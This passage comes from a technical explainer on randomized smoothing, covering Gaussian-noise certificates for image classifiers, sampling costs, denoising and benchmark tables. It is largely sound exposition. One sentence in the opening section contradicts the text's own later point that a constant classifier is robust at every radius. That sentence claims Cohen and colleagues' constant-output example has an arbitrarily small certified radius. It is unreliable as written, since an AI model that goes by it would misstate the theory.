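With more classes, the same argument also limits how much the runner-up's probability $p_B$ can rise. An attack of length $\|\delta\|$ lowers $\Phi^{-1}(p_A)$ by at most $\|\delta\|/\sigma$ and raises $\Phi^{-1}(p_B)$ by at most the same amount. Closing the gap between them therefore takes an attack of length at least $\sigma/2$ times the gap, which explains the factor 1/2.

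The worst case in step 2 is a real classifier, so no proof that uses only $p_A$ and $p_B$ can certify a larger radius. For a linear two-class rule, $R$ equals the distance to the decision boundary. For other classifiers, the true radius can be much larger. Cohen and colleagues construct an example in which $g$ returns the same class for every input, but the certified radius can be made arbitrarily small.

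The proof assumes nothing about $f$, which can even be random. A network with dropout left on during prediction could therefore still have a certificate, but it would come from the Gaussian noise on the input.

Voting also makes the guarantee stronger than one for single noisy predictions. If $\sigma = 0.5$ and $p_A = 0.99$, an attack of length 1 can reduce class A's probability to as low as $\Phi(2.33-2) \approx 0.63$. A single noisy prediction would then be wrong at most 37% of the time, but the vote would still choose A because its probability stays above one half.

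### Sampling, abstention and cost

Nobody can compute $p_A$ exactly for a neural network, so the certificate relies on sampling. Cohen and colleagues use the following procedure.

1. Classify 100 noisy copies of the input and take the most common label as the candidate.
2. Classify 100,000 new noisy copies and count how often the candidate appears.
3. Compute a lower confidence limit for $p_A$ from the count, with error probability $\alpha = 0.001$.
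4. If the limit is above 1/2, return the candidate and the radius $\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(\text{limit})$. Otherwise abstain.

Step 2 uses new samples because a label can win the vote by chance, and estimating its probability from the same votes would then tend to give too high a value. The last step assigns all the remaining probability to a single runner-up. This is usually close to the truth, but when it isn't, the certified radius can be much smaller than the exact one. If $p_A = 0.6$ and every other class has at most 0.1, the exact radius at $\sigma = 0.5$ is 0.38, and the procedure certifies at most 0.13.

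The number of samples limits the radius that can be certified. Even if all $n$ samples have the same label, the lower limit for $p_A$ is only $\alpha^{1/n}$. With $n = 100{,}000$ and $\alpha = 0.001$, this is 0.99993, so the radius is at most $3.8\sigma$. Ten times as many samples would raise the maximum only to about $4.35\sigma$.

Cohen and colleagues needed 110 seconds to certify one ImageNet image. At that rate, certifying the 50,000 validation images would take more than 1,500 GPU-hours, a figure *RRISE* (2026) also gives. *RRISE* trains a second network to predict the vote directly and then calibrates its radii on other data. *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (2026) replaces much of the sampling with a formula based on a local linear approximation of the network, and reports certification nearly ten times as fast.

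Predicting without computing a radius takes much less computation. With 100 samples, an ImageNet prediction took 0.15 seconds. The classifier was right on 65% of images and abstained on 12% because the vote was too close. With 10,000 samples, it was right on 69% and abstained on 1%. An attacker can exploit abstention, because a change slightly shorter than the certified radius may bring the vote so close to a tie that the classifier abstains, even though the ideal $g$'s prediction is unchanged.

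*LipNeXt* (2026), which develops certificates without sampling, argues that a small chance of a false certificate is unacceptable where security is critical, and that reducing this chance takes many more samples. The first point depends on the application, but the second seems overstated. When all samples agree, cutting the error probability from one in a thousand to one in a million takes only twice as many samples for the same radius. With the number of samples fixed at 100,000, the same cut lowers the maximum radius from $3.8\sigma$ to $3.6\sigma$. Sampling still requires many passes per image, which is a real disadvantage.

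### Why the base network must train with noise

The theorem holds however the base network was trained, but it gives a useful radius only if the network classifies noisy images well. For a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels, which has 150,528 values, noise with $\sigma = 0.5$ has a typical length of about 194, far greater than the changes the certificate covers. A network trained only on clean images has not been trained on inputs with this much noise.

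Lecuyer and colleagues found that leaving the noise out of training reduced certified accuracy to almost zero. Certified accuracy at radius $r$ is the share of test images that the classifier labels correctly with a certified radius of at least $r$. *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* includes a comparison on CIFAR-10 with Laplace noise, in which Lecuyer and colleagues' method certified 55.7% of images with noise in training and 10.6% without it. Random guessing would be right 10% of the time. These figures are for a radius of 0.5 measured by the sum of the absolute pixel changes, so they aren't comparable with those below.

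Cohen and colleagues trained with the same $\sigma$ they used for prediction. Training with a different $\sigma$ gave worse results, and too little noise seemed to do more harm than too much. Minimising the average loss under noise is justified in the same way as for the random self-ensemble, with the network's softmax probabilities in place of its votes.

When noise is added inside the network, training can make the earlier layers amplify the signal, which weakens the noise relative to the signal and invalidates the certificate. Lecuyer and colleagues prevent this by limiting how much those layers can magnify a change in the input.

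Another option is to remove the noise before classification. In *(Certified!!) Adversarial Robustness for Free!*, Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues (2022) combined an existing image classifier with an existing diffusion model, a type of image generator that learns to remove Gaussian noise. They rescaled each noisy copy to match a noise level used in the diffusion model's training, denoised it in one step and classified the result. The denoiser and classifier together serve as $f$ in the theorem, so the same certificate applies. Neither model needs retraining, because the diffusion model has already been trained with noise.

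Denoised images still differ slightly from clean ones. *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift* (2025) trains the classifier on the denoiser's most harmful errors, which raised certified accuracy at a radius of 1.25 on MNIST from 89.8% to 92.0%.

### Certified accuracy, then and now

In the 2019 ImageNet results, more noise allows larger certified radii but lowers ordinary accuracy. Each table entry is a certified accuracy, and the column for radius 0 gives ordinary accuracy.

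| Noise $\sigma$ | 0 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.5 | 2.0 | 3.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 67% | 49% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 0.50 | 57% | 46% | 37% | 29% | 0% | 0% |
| 1.00 | 44% | 38% | 33% | 26% | 19% | 12% |

The zeros are due to the sampling limit of $3.8\sigma$, which is 0.95 in the first row and 1.9 in the second. They don't show that attacks succeed at those distances.

Later methods have raised these figures considerably. The next table uses the best noise level for each radius.

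| Method | ImageNet, 0.5 | ImageNet, 1.0 | ImageNet, 2.0 | CIFAR-10, 0.25 | CIFAR-10, 0.5 | CIFAR-10, 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cohen and colleagues | 49% | 37% | 19% | 61% | 43% | 22% |
| Carlini and colleagues | 71.1% | 54.3% | 29.5% | 79.3% | 65.5% | 35.5% |
| Lei and colleagues | 64.0% | 51.2% | 32.6% | 73.4% | 61.4% | 39.2% |

The last row is from *Robust Representation Consistency Model via Contrastive Denoising* (Lei, Berner and colleagues, 2025). They train one network to give an image similar internal representations at different noise levels, so it needs no separate denoiser. Their largest model took 101 seconds per ImageNet image with 100,000 samples. A smaller one took 6 seconds with 10,000 samples and still reached 62.6% at a radius of 0.5.

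Lei and colleagues say that their method beats diffusion-based ones at every radius on ImageNet, but they compare it with a rerun of Carlini and colleagues' method that uses a smaller classifier. Carlini and colleagues' original figures, which benefit from a stronger classifier and extra training data, are higher than Lei and colleagues' at radii 0.5 and 1.0. Lei and colleagues also tested only 500 images per dataset, so each of their figures has a standard error of about two percentage points.

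A single noise level can't be best for both small and large radii. Sun, Mao and Vechev (2025), in *Dual Randomized Smoothing*, let the noise level vary between inputs. They prove that the certificate remains valid if the level is constant throughout the certified region. A second smoothed classifier chooses the level for each input and certifies a radius within which that choice stays the same. The final radius is the smaller of this one and the radius certified for the prediction itself. On ImageNet, the method improved certified accuracy by 8.6%, 17.1% and 9.1% in relative terms at radii of 0.5, 1.0 and 1.5. On CIFAR-10, it increased the computation needed for prediction by about 60%.

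### Which attacks the radius covers

The certified radius limits the $\ell_2$ norm of the change to the input, which is its ordinary length. With pixel values between 0 and 1, a radius of 1.0 covers a change of 255 brightness levels in one pixel value, or of 8 levels in about 1,000 of them. Many attacks instead limit the $\ell_\infty$ norm, the largest change to any single value, and alter the whole image slightly. Changing all 150,528 values of an ImageNet image by 8 levels gives an $\ell_2$ norm of about 12, four times the largest radius in the tables.

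An $\ell_2$ certificate implies an $\ell_\infty$ one, but the radius shrinks by a factor of $\sqrt d$, where $d$ is the number of input values (*Rethinking Randomized Smoothing from the Perspective of Scalability*, 2023). For an ImageNet image, an $\ell_2$ radius of 1.0 becomes an $\ell_\infty$ radius of about two thirds of one brightness level.

Three results from 2020 show that a different noise distribution won't solve this.

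- Blum, Dick and colleagues (2020), in *Random Smoothing Might be Unable to Certify $\ell_\infty$ Robustness for High-Dimensional Images*, prove that noise which certifies an $\ell_\infty$ radius $r$ for every base classifier must have a standard deviation of order $r\sqrt d$ in 99% of the pixels.
- Kumar, Levine and colleagues (2020), in *Curse of Dimensionality on Randomized Smoothing for Certifiable Robustness*, prove for a broad class of noise, drawn independently for each pixel, that the largest certifiable $\ell_\infty$ radius shrinks like $1/\sqrt d$. Within the family of generalised Gaussians, ordinary Gaussian noise is the best choice up to a constant.
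- *Randomized Smoothing of All Shapes and Sizes* (2020) reaches the same $1/\sqrt d$ limit for any smoothing method that uses only the probability of the correct class under noise.

These limits are less severe when extra pixels only add resolution. Cohen and colleagues show that doubling an image's width and height allows twice the noise, because averaging each block of four pixels restores the original noise level. The $\ell_2$ radius and $\sqrt d$ both double, so the $\ell_\infty$ radius stays the same. Higher resolution therefore needn't make the certificate worse, but it doesn't enlarge an $\ell_\infty$ radius that is already tiny. The impossibility results also don't rule out proofs that use more information about the network than its class probabilities.

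### Why this proof is easier than a generalisation bound

A generalisation bound has to deal with an unknown data distribution and with weights that depend on the training data. Smoothing avoids both problems because the noise distribution is known exactly and the weights are fixed before the noise is drawn. Drawing fresh samples takes only computing time. We can therefore estimate $p_A$ by counting how often one fixed function returns a label, so the proof needs neither uniform convergence nor any measure of complexity.

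The theorem uses only the probability of each final label, so its proof doesn't have to track the noise through the layers. It therefore holds for ReLU networks of any depth and for noise of any size. Proofs about dropout, by contrast, have to track the effect of the masks through the network and then through training. Here, whether training with noise produced a good network is measured, not proved: if it didn't, $p_A$ is low and the radius is small or zero.

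A certificate covers one input at a time and doesn't guarantee that the prediction is correct. If $g$ classifies a cat as a dog, the certificate guarantees that $g$ also classifies nearby images as dogs. It doesn't cover the base classifier $f$ on its own, which may still change its answer after a tiny change to the input.

Certified accuracy counts only correct predictions, but a useless classifier can still score higher than a useful one. *Revisiting Certified Defense with Differential Privacy on Vision Transformers* points out that a classifier that always returns the same class, whatever its input, is robust at every radius. On CIFAR-10 its certified accuracy would be 10% at any radius. Cohen and colleagues' classifier with $\sigma = 0.5$ has an ordinary accuracy of 66%, but its certified accuracy at a radius of 1.5 is 8%.
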